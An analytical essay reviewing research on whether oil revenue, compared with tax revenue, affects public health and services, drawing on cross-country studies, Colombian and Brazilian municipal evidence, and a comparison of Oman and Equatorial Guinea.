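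There is good evidence that GDP is partly a result of oil. Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, where petroleum can form, to predict how much oil countries produced between 1966 and 2008. More oil raised GDP per person, but it also increased corruption and reduced democracy and tax revenue. Edwards compared countries with similar incomes and institutions of similar quality, which could hide some of the harm from oil. If oil makes officials more corrupt and corrupt officials let clinics decay, a comparison between equally corrupt countries will miss the resulting deaths.

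Leaving GDP out therefore shows whether people are healthier with oil than without it. Controlling for GDP comes closer to testing whether a government's dependence on taxpayers matters, but equal GDP is a poor indicator of equal resources.

GDP includes money that never reaches households. Suppose two countries each produce $10,000 per person. In the country without oil, families keep $7,000 and the government collects $3,000. In the oil state, foreign companies take $2,000, the government takes $6,000, and families earn $2,000. More children may die in the oil state because their parents are poorer, even if the government spends generously on health. One could still blame the government for not giving families more of its money, but that is a different failing from neglecting epidemics.

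Countries also need time to turn money into health. Most countries that became rich without oil did so over several decades, while they trained nurses, laid water pipes and sent girls to school. An oil state can reach the same income in ten years, when most of its mothers have never been to school. Countries that grew rich without oil may also have had unusually capable governments to begin with. Both differences would make oil states have worse health than other countries at the same income, even if their rulers cared just as much about saving lives.

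Whether studies control for GDP does not explain every disagreement between them. Grecu and Bataille got almost identical results with and without that control. Lyatuu and colleagues controlled for income at the start of each five-year period and still found a gain. But their result concerns a temporary boom, and a government might spend a windfall well for five years yet do less over fifty years than one that had always depended on taxpayers.

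### Insecure rulers and wasted money

Average effects may also hide large differences between oil-funded autocracies. Bellinger and Fails (2021), in *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, studied only countries that were not democracies and found that oil was most harmful to child survival when leaders had short time horizons. They argue that insecure leaders spend oil money on patronage to hold their supporters together, at the expense of services for everyone else.

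This fits Olson's argument about autocrats who expect to fall soon. It also complicates the idea that oil is dangerous because it frees rulers from taxpayers. Two autocrats who depend equally little on taxes may treat children's health very differently because only one expects to be in office in ten years.

Nobody can observe how long a ruler expects to last, and the time a ruler actually spends in office can be a poor guide. In Cameroon, which Bellinger and Fails used as a case study, Paul Biya became president in 1982, survived an attempted coup in 1984 and was still in office four decades later. Researchers have to infer expectations from signs of instability, but instability can also kill children in other ways. In a country close to a coup, clinics may be closed and nurses unpaid whatever the ruler plans to do with the oil money.

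Oil governments may also spend money on health without getting much for it. *Wasted windfalls* (Keller, 2019) examined 119 countries from 2000 to 2015 using stochastic frontier analysis, which estimates the best health a country could achieve with its resources and separates any shortfall into bad luck and inefficiency. Keller found that unexpectedly high oil revenue increased inefficiency and held life expectancy below its potential. He used changes in the world oil price to check that the waste resulted from the oil money rather than the reverse.

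The waste was greater in democracies than in autocracies, and it affected women and children more. This counts against the view that voters make up for the absence of taxpayers. One possible reason is that elected politicians are under pressure to spend a windfall quickly and visibly, for example by opening a hospital before there are enough nurses to staff it. Keller's own suggested mechanisms are transparency and inequality. Whatever the cause, waste doesn't show that a government is indifferent to its people. A government that overpays for vaccines may care a great deal about vaccinating people but have too much money to watch prices.

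### Democracy and the autocracies missing from the data

Studies have long disagreed about whether democracy reduces infant and child mortality. *Where has democracy helped the poor* lists at least six studies in which transitions to democracy were followed by lower infant or child mortality, and two that found little or no difference. One of those two is Ross's *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), which argued that earlier researchers had left out many of the autocracies that did well.

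The omission was mostly accidental. Statistical software usually drops any country that lacks a figure for one of the variables, and autocracies are more likely to have gaps. Many communist governments, for example, did not publish internationally comparable income figures, so a researcher who controlled for income would lose them from the sample, even though they often did well on child health.

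Suppose there are ten autocracies. Five have under-five mortality of 40 per 1,000 but publish no usable income figures, and the other five have mortality of 120 and do publish them. The average across all ten is 80, the same as in democracies. A researcher who needs income figures will include only the five autocracies at 120, and will wrongly conclude that democracy saves 40 children per 1,000.

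Ross estimated the missing figures statistically instead of dropping the countries that lacked them. He also adjusted for the worldwide fall in child deaths, which happened as democracy spread and could easily be mistaken for its effect. After these corrections, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but Ross suspected that the benefits went mainly to middle- and upper-income families.

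The same gaps weaken research on oil. Brock Smith left out the former Soviet countries, several of which have a lot of oil and gas, because they had no GDP data from before the Soviet collapse. Lyatuu and colleagues estimated missing values for some of their variables. An autocracy can also publish figures that are too flattering, which would bias the results in the opposite direction to the bias Ross identified. Estimating missing values does not correct false figures that have been published.

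The case for democracy looks stronger for adults. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky et al., 2019) covered 170 countries over 46 years and measured democratic experience, which combines how democratic a country is with how long it has been so. In the decade after a transition to democracy, adult life expectancy rose by 3% compared with other countries, according to a presentation of the results in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democracy Matters in Global Health*. For a fifteen-year-old who could expect to live another 55 years, that would add about 20 months.

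Most of the gain came from fewer deaths from heart disease and other chronic illnesses. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that foreign donors have concentrated their funding on infectious disease and child health, in autocracies and democracies alike. Heart patients need doctors and regular medicine for years, which governments mostly have to fund themselves. If that is right, a low child death rate in a poor autocracy may be due more to its donors than to its ruler, and much of the benefit of democracy lies in chronic care, which has little to do with epidemics or earthquakes.

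Elections seem to be the part of democracy that matters most for health. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* (2025), a review, notes that when Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, its association with deaths from chronic disease disappeared. The review concludes that most studies link democracy to better health, but that researchers have yet to establish what its other features contribute.

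Evidence from families in Africa also suggests that being able to replace a leader matters more than holding a vote. In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012), Masayuki Kudamatsu compared children of the same mother born before and after their country became more democratic, which removes many differences between families. The data came from mothers' own reports of births and deaths rather than official statistics. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points where multiparty elections brought in a new leader, but did not fall where they kept the old leader in office.

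Advocates sometimes claim much larger benefits. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, states in *The Case for Democracy* that a high level of democracy leads to infant mortality 94% lower than in dictatorships. For a country with 80 infant deaths per 1,000 births, that would mean a fall to about five, close to the rate in the United States. Elections alone could hardly do that, and the gap probably includes much of the difference in wealth between established democracies and closed dictatorships. V-Dem also reports that infant mortality starts to fall only once a country scores above 0.4 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. The effect becomes pronounced above 0.7 and takes more than a decade to appear in full. A government that has held flawed elections for only a few years should therefore show little benefit.

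Averages across all transitions to democracy can also mislead. If democracy lowered child mortality in half the countries that adopted it and raised it in the other half, the average effect could be zero even though democracy mattered in every country. *Where has democracy helped the poor* therefore examines transitions country by country.

Oil might do harm by delaying democracy, and the size of that harm can be estimated very roughly. In Brock Smith's data for Africa and the Middle East, 32 countries without major resources were not democracies in 1970, and 16 of them were by 2008. None of the eight newly resource-rich autocracies in those regions had become a democracy by then. Smith estimates that becoming a producer made a country about 19 percentage points less likely to be a democracy, though across all the developing countries in his study this could be chance. If democracy adds a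 year and eight months to adult life, being 19 points less likely to have it would shorten adult life by about four months on average.

### Rare catastrophes in average death rates

Average mortality mostly reflects ordinary deaths. A country of ten million people might have 80,000 deaths in a normal year. If a cyclone kills 10,000 people once every thirty years, it adds an average of about 330 deaths a year, or 0.4%. Preventing all of those deaths would barely change the country's position in an international ranking of life expectancy, and slightly better treatment for pneumonia could make more difference.

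Very large catastrophes appear in the data. The lowest life expectancy in Lyatuu and colleagues' figures is 24 years, for Cambodia in 1975, the year the Khmer Rouge took power. But researchers who want to know the effect of oil or democracy usually try to keep such events from distorting their results. Bollyky and colleagues excluded deaths from HIV from their measure of life expectancy, because the epidemic and the aid it attracted would have obscured the effect of democracy. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the deadliest new epidemic of the period. Researchers also commonly subtract changes shared by all countries in the same year, so a pandemic that killed the same proportion of people everywhere would not show up in their results. Wigley's data end in 2011 and those of Lyatuu and colleagues in 2015, so neither covers COVID-19.

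Many governments face no mass catastrophe during the years that researchers study. If a country has a 2% chance of a severe earthquake each year, there is about a 40% chance that none will strike in 45 years. If none does, a government that enforced building codes would have the same number of earthquake deaths as one that sold exemptions from them. The careful government might even have higher overall mortality if it spent money on stronger schools that it could have spent on clinics.

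Child mortality is somewhat more informative about epidemics, because measles and other vaccine-preventable diseases have killed many young children. But it also reflects clean water, food, malaria and care during birth, so child mortality can fall while a country's vaccination programme decays. Direct studies of vaccine coverage, famine deaths and disaster deaths avoid this problem.

A national average also does not show where people die. Suppose a tenth of a country's children live in a remote province where 150 in every 1,000 die before age five, compared with 40 in every 1,000 elsewhere. The national rate is 51. If the government lowers the rate outside the province to 30 and does nothing inside it, the national rate falls to 42, even though children in the province are as likely to die as before.

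## Tax money compared with resource money inside one country

Oil states differ from other countries in more ways than statisticians can adjust for. Towns in one country share far more, including a constitution, courts and election rules. If a town improves its water when its property tax revenue rises but not when its oil revenue does, neither regime type nor national culture can explain the difference. Colombia and Brazil suit this kind of comparison because their elected local governments pay for many basic services, partly with taxes they collect themselves and partly with money allocated by formula.

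### Property tax and oil royalties in Colombia

*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compares the effects of extra property tax revenue and extra oil royalties in 969 Colombian municipalities from 2005 to 2011. Martínez needed changes in revenue that the municipalities had not chosen. A municipality may raise taxes just when its people start wanting better services, which would distort a simple comparison of high-tax and low-tax municipalities.

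Martínez used updates to taxable property values as the source of changes in property tax revenue. A national agency keeps the register of these values and mostly decided which town would be updated next. The law requires an update every five years, but urban updates came after more than eleven years on average. An update raised property tax revenue by about 25%. For royalties, he used changes in the world price of oil, as Lyatuu and colleagues did for whole countries. Colombia exports too little oil to influence that price, and a fixed formula set each town's share of the royalties.

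The law biased the comparison in favour of oil money. Municipalities could spend most of their property tax as they liked, but they had to spend at least 75% of royalties on education, health, drinking water and sanitation until they met certain targets. On average, oil towns were short of every target in 2005.

Property tax still improved services much more than royalties did. An extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per resident, about $4 at the time, raised school enrolment by 1.4% and improved a water quality score by 14%. A revaluation also raised the chance that a town's water was safe to drink by 7.6 percentage points, and the chance that all its poor residents had health insurance by 3 points. The effects of an equal sum in royalties were at most a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

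Oil towns received so much money that even a tiny effect per peso could add up. At the 2008 price peak, the average oil town got 100,000 pesos per resident more than in 2005, while a revaluation brought in only 6,000. In one weakly significant estimate, 10,000 pesos of royalties improved the water score by 1%. If that is right, the 2008 windfall improved the score by about 10%, nearly as much as a revaluation did with far less money. But when Martínez added up royalties over several years, to allow for slow projects, more oil money was associated with worse water and lower insurance coverage.

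Neither source of money detectably changed infant mortality. Martínez notes that vaccine-preventable diseases caused only 1% of deaths in the first five months of life in 2001. The central government also supplied vaccines free, so a negligent mayor could fail to run a vaccination campaign but could not save money by not buying doses. The result for water is probably the most relevant to catastrophe protection, because cholera and typhoid spread through dirty water.

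The towns spent their royalties mostly on construction and equipment, as they did with their property tax. But 10,000 pesos per resident in property tax led to 1.4 more schools in a municipality, while the same amount in royalties led to 0.007. Each additional 10,000 pesos in royalties also made a mayor one percentage point more likely to be prosecuted by the national watchdog, compared with an average of 19%. The mayor of Yopal had paid for spa treatments for city hall workers, and Arauca lost $5 million in royalties after entrusting them to an informal firm that went bankrupt. Prosecutors may watch oil towns more closely, which would exaggerate the effect on prosecutions. However, Ayala-García and Dall'erba, in *The natural resource curse*, also found that royalties made Colombian municipalities less efficient at providing education and health care.

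Olson's revenue motive can hardly explain why property tax did so much better than resource money. Cleaner water might make houses more valuable, but the tax register would not reflect this until its next update, typically a decade later. Colombian mayors serve four years and cannot run for re-election, so a mayor who fixed the water supply would see little of the extra tax. Pressure from residents is a likelier explanation, since even a mayor who cannot run again may want to avoid trouble in office and have a career afterwards.

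### Where Brazil's oil money went

Offshore oil in Brazil affects coastal towns mainly through the royalties their governments receive, because the rigs are far out at sea and create few local jobs. In VoxEU's *Oil windfalls and living standards*, the economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels compare municipal accounts with the services residents received. Oil towns reported spending significantly more on housing, education, health, transport and payments to households. But when the economists looked at housing, roads, schools and clinics, they found small improvements in some areas, no change in others and slight declines elsewhere. They called the shortfall "missing money". Household incomes also hardly rose, although municipal employees' houses got bigger.

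Katovich, in *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, found a similar shortfall after the larger discoveries that oil companies announced between 2000 and 2017. He used towns where companies had drilled offshore but found nothing major as a comparison. In towns where the expected money arrived, health spending per resident was 42% higher ten years after the first discovery, but measures of public services had declined relative to the comparison towns. Slow construction may explain some of this.

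Other towns expected an oil windfall that never came. Their total revenue per resident was 45% lower than in the comparison towns, and their health spending was 30% lower. Their services also got worse. Some of the damage attributed to oil money may therefore come from planning around money that never arrives.

A large oil income does not guarantee better public health or services. Agência Pública's *Towns awash with oil royalties are still among the poorest in Brazil* (2025) looked at the fifteen municipalities with the most oil revenue per person. More than half had rates of infant mortality and preventable death that were average or worse for their states, which is roughly what one would expect of ordinary towns without that revenue. One of the fifteen, Presidente Kennedy, received nearly 390,000 reais per resident between 1999 and 2024, or about 15,000 a year, yet residents in one of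 its beach districts still relied on bottled water.

Some evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. *Efeito das Receitas Petrolíferas nos Indicadores de Saúde dos Municípios* (2023) linked royalties in Rio de Janeiro state to fewer newborn deaths and lower levels of neglected diseases. Because it covers one state and only 2019 and 2020, it is weaker evidence than the studies that follow many towns through price changes or discoveries, but it suggests that royalties may sometimes improve health.

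### Local taxes and federal transfers in Brazil

If Brazilian towns waste oil money, they might waste tax money too. Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, tested this using a federal programme that lent municipalities money to modernise their tax offices. Towns chose whether to apply, but constraints on the lender determined when each could start. Gadenne looked for signs that the towns' finances and schools were already improving while they waited, and found none.

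The programme raised tax revenue by about 10 reais per resident a year, or 10%. For each extra 10 reais, the number of municipal classrooms per school-age child rose by 4 to 5%, and an index of school quality improved by a tenth of a standard deviation.

Gadenne compared this with federal transfers that rise abruptly when a town's population passes one of fourteen thresholds. Passing a threshold brought in 12 to 14 reais more per resident. Towns could spend this money as freely as their own taxes, but schools did not measurably improve. Most of the towns in the tax programme were larger and richer than those near the thresholds, so they might have spent any money better. But even in the few towns that joined the programme and passed thresholds, the transfers had no visible effect.

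Neither taxes nor transfers increased the number of municipal health units. Gadenne suggests that the programme mainly brought more people into the tax system, and that governments may have responded more to what those people wanted. Other research suggests that middle-income Brazilians want more education spending than poorer ones do. If governments provide what taxpayers ask for, they may build classrooms well before flood defences.

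Unearned money has also worked well in Brazil under other conditions. In earlier research that Gadenne discusses, Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison found that the same kind of transfer raised schooling and literacy in the 1980s. Municipalities were poorer then, and transfers rose by about 2.5% of local output in rural areas, compared with less than 0.3% in the later period. A town with almost no schools may build some with whatever money it gets.

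### Why tax money might buy more

Neither study supports the reasonable explanation that a careful mayor might hesitate to hire teachers with royalties because the money could vanish the next year if the oil price fell. In Brazil, the transfers were steadier than local taxes. In Colombia, towns spent their royalties about as fully as their tax revenue once Martínez allowed for delays, yet got much less for the money.

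Dependence on outside money may still matter in a crisis. *Macroeconomic fluctuations and the prioritization of healthcare funding by local governments* covers 5,461 Brazilian municipalities. Those that relied more on state and federal transfers for health funding cut social spending by about 1.3% in recessions, compared with 0.2% in those that relied more on their own revenue. The second group is probably also richer, which may explain part of the difference.

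Windfalls can also change who runs for office. Katovich found that discovery announcements drew less-educated candidates into local politics, and Baragwanath attributes cycles of corruption in Brazil's oil towns to corrupt candidates who run during booms. But worse politicians cannot fully explain the advantage of tax money. Both Martínez and Gadenne compared changes within a single mayor's term, and tax money still did more for schools and, in Colombia, for safe drinking water.

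Another possibility is that residents do not know how much money has arrived. Property owners see their tax bills go up, but to learn how much royalties have risen, they would have to follow oil prices and output or read municipal accounts. Caselli and Michaels cite a survey in Brazil's largest oil-producing municipality in which many residents had little idea of the size of its windfall. Gadenne found that taxes did significantly more for schools than transfers did in towns without a local radio station, but found no statistically significant difference in towns with one. This fits the explanation, although towns with radio stations probably differ from the others in other ways too.

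People may also object more strongly to the misuse of money that was once theirs. If an official steals $10 that you paid in tax, it feels like a loss. If an official steals $10 of oil money that might have been spent on you, it feels like a gain you missed. You get no benefit from the money in either case, but people generally mind losses more than missed gains.

Experiments can separate this reaction from ignorance about the budget because the researcher controls what participants know. Martínez cites two, Paler (2013) and Martin (2014), in which participants could give up something of their own to punish a misbehaving government. Even with the same information, they were more willing to do so when the government's money came from taxes. Better information about oil revenue would therefore probably not make residents watch it as closely as they watch their taxes.

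Outside experiments, the evidence that taxpayers demand more is weaker. In Colombia, an extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per resident was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a demonstration about public services, from an average of 2.8%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. People do notice the tax. *Colombia’s Property Tax Surge Sparks a National Debate Over Who’s to Blame* (Falah, 2026) describes a dispute over revaluations that involved the president, opposition leaders and thousands of taxpayers. But the taxpayers were angry about having to pay, which may lead a mayor to cut the tax instead of cleaning the water.

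Institutions can limit the harm from windfalls even when residents pay little attention. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) studied about 950 Brazilian municipalities and found that royalties helped incumbents win re-election particularly where local institutions were weak. There, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. According to Martínez, researchers in Norway found that extra income from hydropower, which is also a resource rent, reduced the efficiency of municipal spending less than other extra revenue did.

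### From towns to states

These results come from places that received extra money on top of several other sources of revenue, and none of them could do without taxpayers altogether. Royalties made up 23% of revenue on average in Colombia's oil-producing and port municipalities, and every town belonged to a country whose national government taxed its people. A national government that wastes its oil money also has no higher government to rely on, while a town that does so can still get vaccines, soldiers and much of its disaster response from the national government.

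An autocrat can also jail people who complain and close radio stations, which a mayor cannot do. Residents of a Brazilian town can vote the mayor out or move to the next town, and federal police may investigate if money disappears. If tax money produces better results mainly because taxpayers can complain safely, its advantage should be smaller in an autocracy. But an autocrat who expects to collect taxes for decades has the revenue motive that Colombian mayors almost entirely lacked. The ten-to-one difference in Colombia is therefore a poor guide to how much an autocracy's people would lose if oil replaced their taxes.

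## Oman and Equatorial Guinea: two oil-funded autocracies compared

Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea to show how differently oil-funded autocrats can treat their people. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, was still president more than forty years later.

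According to Eibl and Hertog, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Neither oil revenue nor the lack of free elections can explain that gap, because the two countries shared both.

### Checking the mortality figures

The comparison seems to use infant mortality for Oman but under-five mortality for Equatorial Guinea, which exaggerates the difference. World Bank data in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* put infant mortality there at 157 per 1,000 births in 1971, almost exactly the figure that the comparison gives for children. UNICEF's *Oman* puts under-five mortality at 11.7 in 2010, so the comparison's figure of 9 is probably an infant rate as well. For Equatorial Guinea, a 2011 household survey cited in Human Rights Watch's *“Manna From Heaven”?* (2017) found 65 infant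 deaths and 113 under-five deaths per 1,000 births, so the comparison's figure of 109 is far too high for an infant rate but about right for children under five.

Under-five mortality rates allow a fairer comparison of the two countries. The figures below for 1990, 2000 and 2024 come from the *UNIGME Child Mortality Report 2025* (2026), by the United Nations' child mortality statisticians. The 1971 figure for Oman comes from IndexMundi's *Oman*, which repeats UN data, and covers only boys, who die slightly more often than girls.

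| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oman | 222 (boys) | 39.4 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 176.7 | 154.5 | 109 | 68.0 |

The two countries started closer together than the original comparison suggests, but a child born in Equatorial Guinea in 2024 was still six to seven times as likely to die before age five as one born in Oman.

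The estimate for Equatorial Guinea is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 35 to 128. When a country has no recent data, UN IGME extends the country's past trend, adjusted towards the global trend, so some of the improvement since 2010 may be projected rather than observed.

Oil also reached Equatorial Guinea about thirty years later than Oman, so comparing the same calendar years favours Oman. But the gap remains over the first two decades of each boom. Mortality among Omani boys fell by 81% between 1971 and 1990. In Equatorial Guinea, under-five mortality fell by 45% between 1995 and 2015, according to World Bank estimates in Human Rights Watch's report, while the average for sub-Saharan Africa fell by 52%. Equatorial Guinea's rate was level with that average when its boom began. By 2015 it was slightly higher, although the country had become far richer than most of the region.

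Climate and malaria probably account for some of the difference from Oman, but Gabon, a neighboring oil producer with a similar climate, has an estimated rate of 32.6, less than half Equatorial Guinea's.

### Oman before and after the coup

When prospectors found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, the country had almost no infrastructure and most of its people could not read. British diplomats there and in Bahrain wrote unusually detailed reports on the Gulf's rulers, and Eibl and Hertog used these to trace why policy changed. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, was determined to stay out of debt and stalled most of the few health and education projects he had started, which annoyed his British advisers. In 1968, with oil revenue growing, he assigned 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

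By then Said was fighting a revolt that had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, a southern region. People there were angry that they remained poor while the sultan grew rich and living standards rose in neighbouring Gulf countries. In 1968 the rebels adopted a Marxist programme and set out to liberate the whole country and other sheikhdoms on the Arabian Peninsula. The leaders were ideologues, but hunger, oppression and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary fighters.

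Said believed that development would only help the rebels. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. Rulers in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model have a similar fear and restrict whatever helps people organise. But Said was also stingy with clinics, which those rulers have no particular reason to withhold.

In 1969 a second revolutionary group began to organise discontented young people across the rest of Oman. That December the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971, and deplored his refusal to provide the hospitals and schools that might have won over young Omanis. In 1970 the new group attacked the armed forces in mainland Oman, and in July Qaboos overthrew his father, Said, with British support.

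Within days Qaboos ordered new schools, health facilities and water distribution. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971. It rose another 70% in 1972, when more than 40% of the budget went to development, including schools and hospitals. The number of pupils grew from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Oman had 13 clinics in 1970 and 29 in 1973.

Qaboos could pay for both clinics and soldiers. By 1975 his government was spending more than 500 million rials a year, of which 45% went to defence and security. The rest was more than thirteen times the entire budget before the expansion. The rebels lost the war in 1976. British diplomats thought the new services were drawing Dhofaris away from the revolt as early as 1970. But the army had also grown much stronger and Iran had sent troops, so it is hard to say how much the clinics contributed to the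 victory.

The effect of the coup is also hard to see in the mortality statistics. In the World Bank series on FRED, infant mortality fell by an average of 7.4 deaths per 1,000 births each year in the 1960s, under Said, and by 7.6 a year from 1970 to 1974. The review *Addressing the Threat of Chronic Diseases in Oman* (2008) gives older figures, with a rate of 118 in 1970 compared with 165 in the World Bank series. In those older figures, infant mortality fell by 13% from 1970 to 1975 and by 38% over the next five years, after the sharp rise in oil revenue and the end of the war. Because the estimates differ so much, spending and clinic records are better evidence than death rates of when the government changed course.

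### Equatorial Guinea's oil boom

Equatorial Guinea entered its oil boom after one of Africa's worst dictatorships. Francisco Macías, its first president after independence from Spain in 1968, banned private schools, the collection of statistics and the word "intellectual". By the time Obiang, his nephew, overthrew him in 1979, a third of the 300,000 inhabitants had gone into exile and the government was believed to have killed at least 20,000 people. Schools and public utilities then reopened, and child mortality began to fall, but the country stayed very poor, with output of $330 per person in 1991, the year oil production began. After Mobil found a much larger field in 1995, output rose to a peak of about $24,300 per person in 2012.

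Between 2009 and 2013, Equatorial Guinea's government took in an average of about $4 billion a year from oil and gas and $400 million from taxes and all other sources, according to Human Rights Watch. Oil and gas supplied about 91% of its revenue, a larger share than in Kuwait today.

In 1997 Equatorial Guinea's government promised to spend 10% of its budget on health and 15% on education and science. In 2011 it spent about 2% on health and 3% on education, according to IMF figures. Countries with similar incomes spent about 14% on each, and none of the roughly 45 that Human Rights Watch compared spent less than 5% on either. The health budget was $92 million, so doubling it would have taken about 2% of that year's oil revenue. Evidently, a rich autocrat won't necessarily pay for protection even when it is cheap. Childhood vaccination, one of the cheapest forms of protection, also declined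 sharply during the oil boom.

Capital projects took 81% of government spending in Equatorial Guinea between 2009 and 2013, compared with about 30% in a typical African budget. The government built roads, ports and airports, some of which the country badly needed. But it also planned to spend $8 billion on Oyala, a new capital in the jungle, as much as it would spend on health in 87 years at the 2011 rate.

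One of the government's budget rules made the imbalance worse. According to the World Bank, the rule reserved oil revenue for physical investment and required running costs to be paid from taxes. It was meant to turn oil into lasting assets, but nurses' wages and medicines are running costs, so they depended on the small part of revenue that came from taxes. The government did not follow the rule strictly, but in 2008 it still spent only $17.7 million of its $90 million health budget on running costs, and the World Bank found that patients' fees had to supplement health workers' salaries.

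Equatorial Guinea's government funded two modern hospitals, staffed almost entirely by foreigners, but most citizens could not afford the fees. Doctors and nurses told Human Rights Watch that ordinary public hospitals turned away patients who couldn't pay in advance. Macías had left the country with few trained doctors, but the staffing of the two modern hospitals shows that the government could hire them from abroad when it wanted to.

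Corruption helps explain the preference for construction. A minister can take a share of the price of a road much more easily than a share of a nurse's salary. Companies wholly or partly owned by the president, his relatives or senior officials won large public contracts, and some businesspeople alleged that officials encouraged them to inflate their bills in return for kickbacks. French prosecutors alleged that €110 million had moved from the treasury to the personal accounts of Obiang's eldest son, whom a Paris court convicted of money laundering in 2017.

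Equatorial Guinea did better on maternal mortality, which fell from 1,050 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1995 to 342 in 2015, well below the regional average of 547. The IMF reported that access to drinking water had also improved markedly, but figures used by Human Rights Watch show it stayed at about half of households for twenty years. International estimates put the population at 845,000 in 2015, while the government put it at 1.2 million. If the government was right, rents per person were about 30% lower than the international estimates imply, though still very large for the region.

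Obiang had reason to fear losing power, but chiefly to a coup. He has never faced a mass revolutionary movement like the one in Oman. In 2012 he justified the new capital by saying that the existing seats of government, both on the coast, left him vulnerable to a coup. Moving the capital inland may make a president safer from a few hundred armed men, but it does nothing to win over the public.

### Revolutionary threats in other countries

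Eibl and Hertog argue that this difference is decisive. In their view, an oil-funded ruler normally keeps the oil income for a small elite, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would expect, but uses welfare to win over the wider population when an organised popular movement threatens to take over the central government. Rivals within the elite don't have this effect, because a ruler can buy them off individually. Separatists don't either, because they want their own state and are unlikely to settle for better clinics. A ruler without oil may want to buy off revolutionaries but struggle to pay for both welfare and soldiers.

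To test this, they used V-Dem's expert ratings of "anti-system movements" and counted a country as threatened once a movement scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it posed a substantial threat to the regime. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as seeking control of the central government, and treated separatist movements as a separate category. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a year in oil rents and had begun production before 2000.

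The main technique, the generalized synthetic control method, estimates what would have happened to each threatened country without the threat. The researcher first looks for hidden trends shared by countries that were not threatened, such as a worldwide expansion of schooling. The researcher then measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before its revolt, which here requires at least ten years of earlier data, and uses this to project the country's later path. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual path and the projected one. For example, if projected secondary school enrolment some years after a revolt begins is 35% and actual enrolment is 50%, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

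The table gives average effects over the 15 years after a threat appeared. The equality scores, also from V-Dem, run from 0 (at least 75% of people lack access to decent basic services) to 4 (fewer than 5% lack it). A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Countries and type of threat | Health equality | Education equality | Primary enrolment (points) | Secondary enrolment (points) | Threatened countries |
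|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oil-rich, seeking the centre | +0.25† | +0.22† | +9.7† | +15.0† | 7 to 16 |
| Oil-poor, seeking the centre | −0.01 | −0.09 | −5.9† | −0.5 | 8 to 16 |
| Oil-rich, separatist | +0.06 | +0.36† | −8.9† | +0.4 | 3 to 5 |
| Oil-poor, separatist | +0.05 | −0.12† | +11.5† | −5.5† | 4 to 7 |

Only oil-rich countries facing movements that sought to take over the central government improved on every measure. Eibl and Hertog got broadly similar results with a second statistical method and when they left out the Middle East and North Africa. The primary school results are the least reliable, partly because few countries had usable data.

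In oil states, only leftist movements had a clear effect, perhaps because religious and far-right movements did not demand that rulers share the wealth, although there were too few cases to be sure. The effect also disappears when mineral rents or foreign aid take the place of oil. Those sums were much smaller, so an effect could have gone undetected, but the finding gives no reason to assume that every kind of rent works like oil.

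None of the four measures counts deaths. Secondary schooling improved the most, but it has little to do with surviving an epidemic or an earthquake. The rise in health equality is more relevant, but it is only about a sixteenth of the scale and depends on experts' judgements of who could get care. Oman's mortality record is encouraging, but the worldwide test doesn't establish that revolutionary threats save lives elsewhere.

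Eibl and Hertog found no general increase in state capacity after such a threat. They describe the Gulf monarchies as good at providing basic services but less successful at regulating their societies or gathering information about them. A government like that could open clinics quickly and still fail to inspect buildings or notice an outbreak early. Repression also increased after these threats, in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries, so the people who gained clinics faced harsher policing.

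### Other explanations for Oman's success

British influence is one rival explanation for Oman's change in policy. Advice alone was not enough, since Britain urged Said for years to spend more and he refused. British officials changed policy mainly by helping to replace him when they thought he was about to lose control of the country. The worldwide result also holds among governments that did not rely on foreign support, although events in Oman might have gone differently without it.

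The character of the two sultans may matter more. Said faced an armed revolt for five years without changing his policy, so a serious threat does not automatically make a ruler generous. By 1966, three years before the revolt's second front opened, Qaboos was complaining privately that his father ignored the people's demands. He might have built clinics even if the country had been at peace, or he might have built them to show that he ruled better than the father he had deposed. But in conversations with British officials, he linked rapid development to the stability of his state. Those officials had supported his coup and may have been inclined to think well of him, but they had little reason to invent this in confidential reports.

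Qaboos also had much more money than Said. Said ruled for only the first few years of oil income, so we can't know how he would have spent the revenue of 1975. His 1968 budget suggests he would have spent very little of it on health.

Eibl and Hertog report that the other Arabian oil monarchies also expanded welfare quickly in response to threats from nationalists and leftists, including in places with no colonial power and no palace coup. In Abu Dhabi, as in Oman, the change came with a new ruler. Sheikh Zayed, who feared communist movements, deposed his tight-fisted brother in 1966 and began a rapid development programme. These cases are not independent, because the same wave of Arab nationalism reached all of them. None of them shows what Gulf rulers would have done with oil and no revolt to fear.

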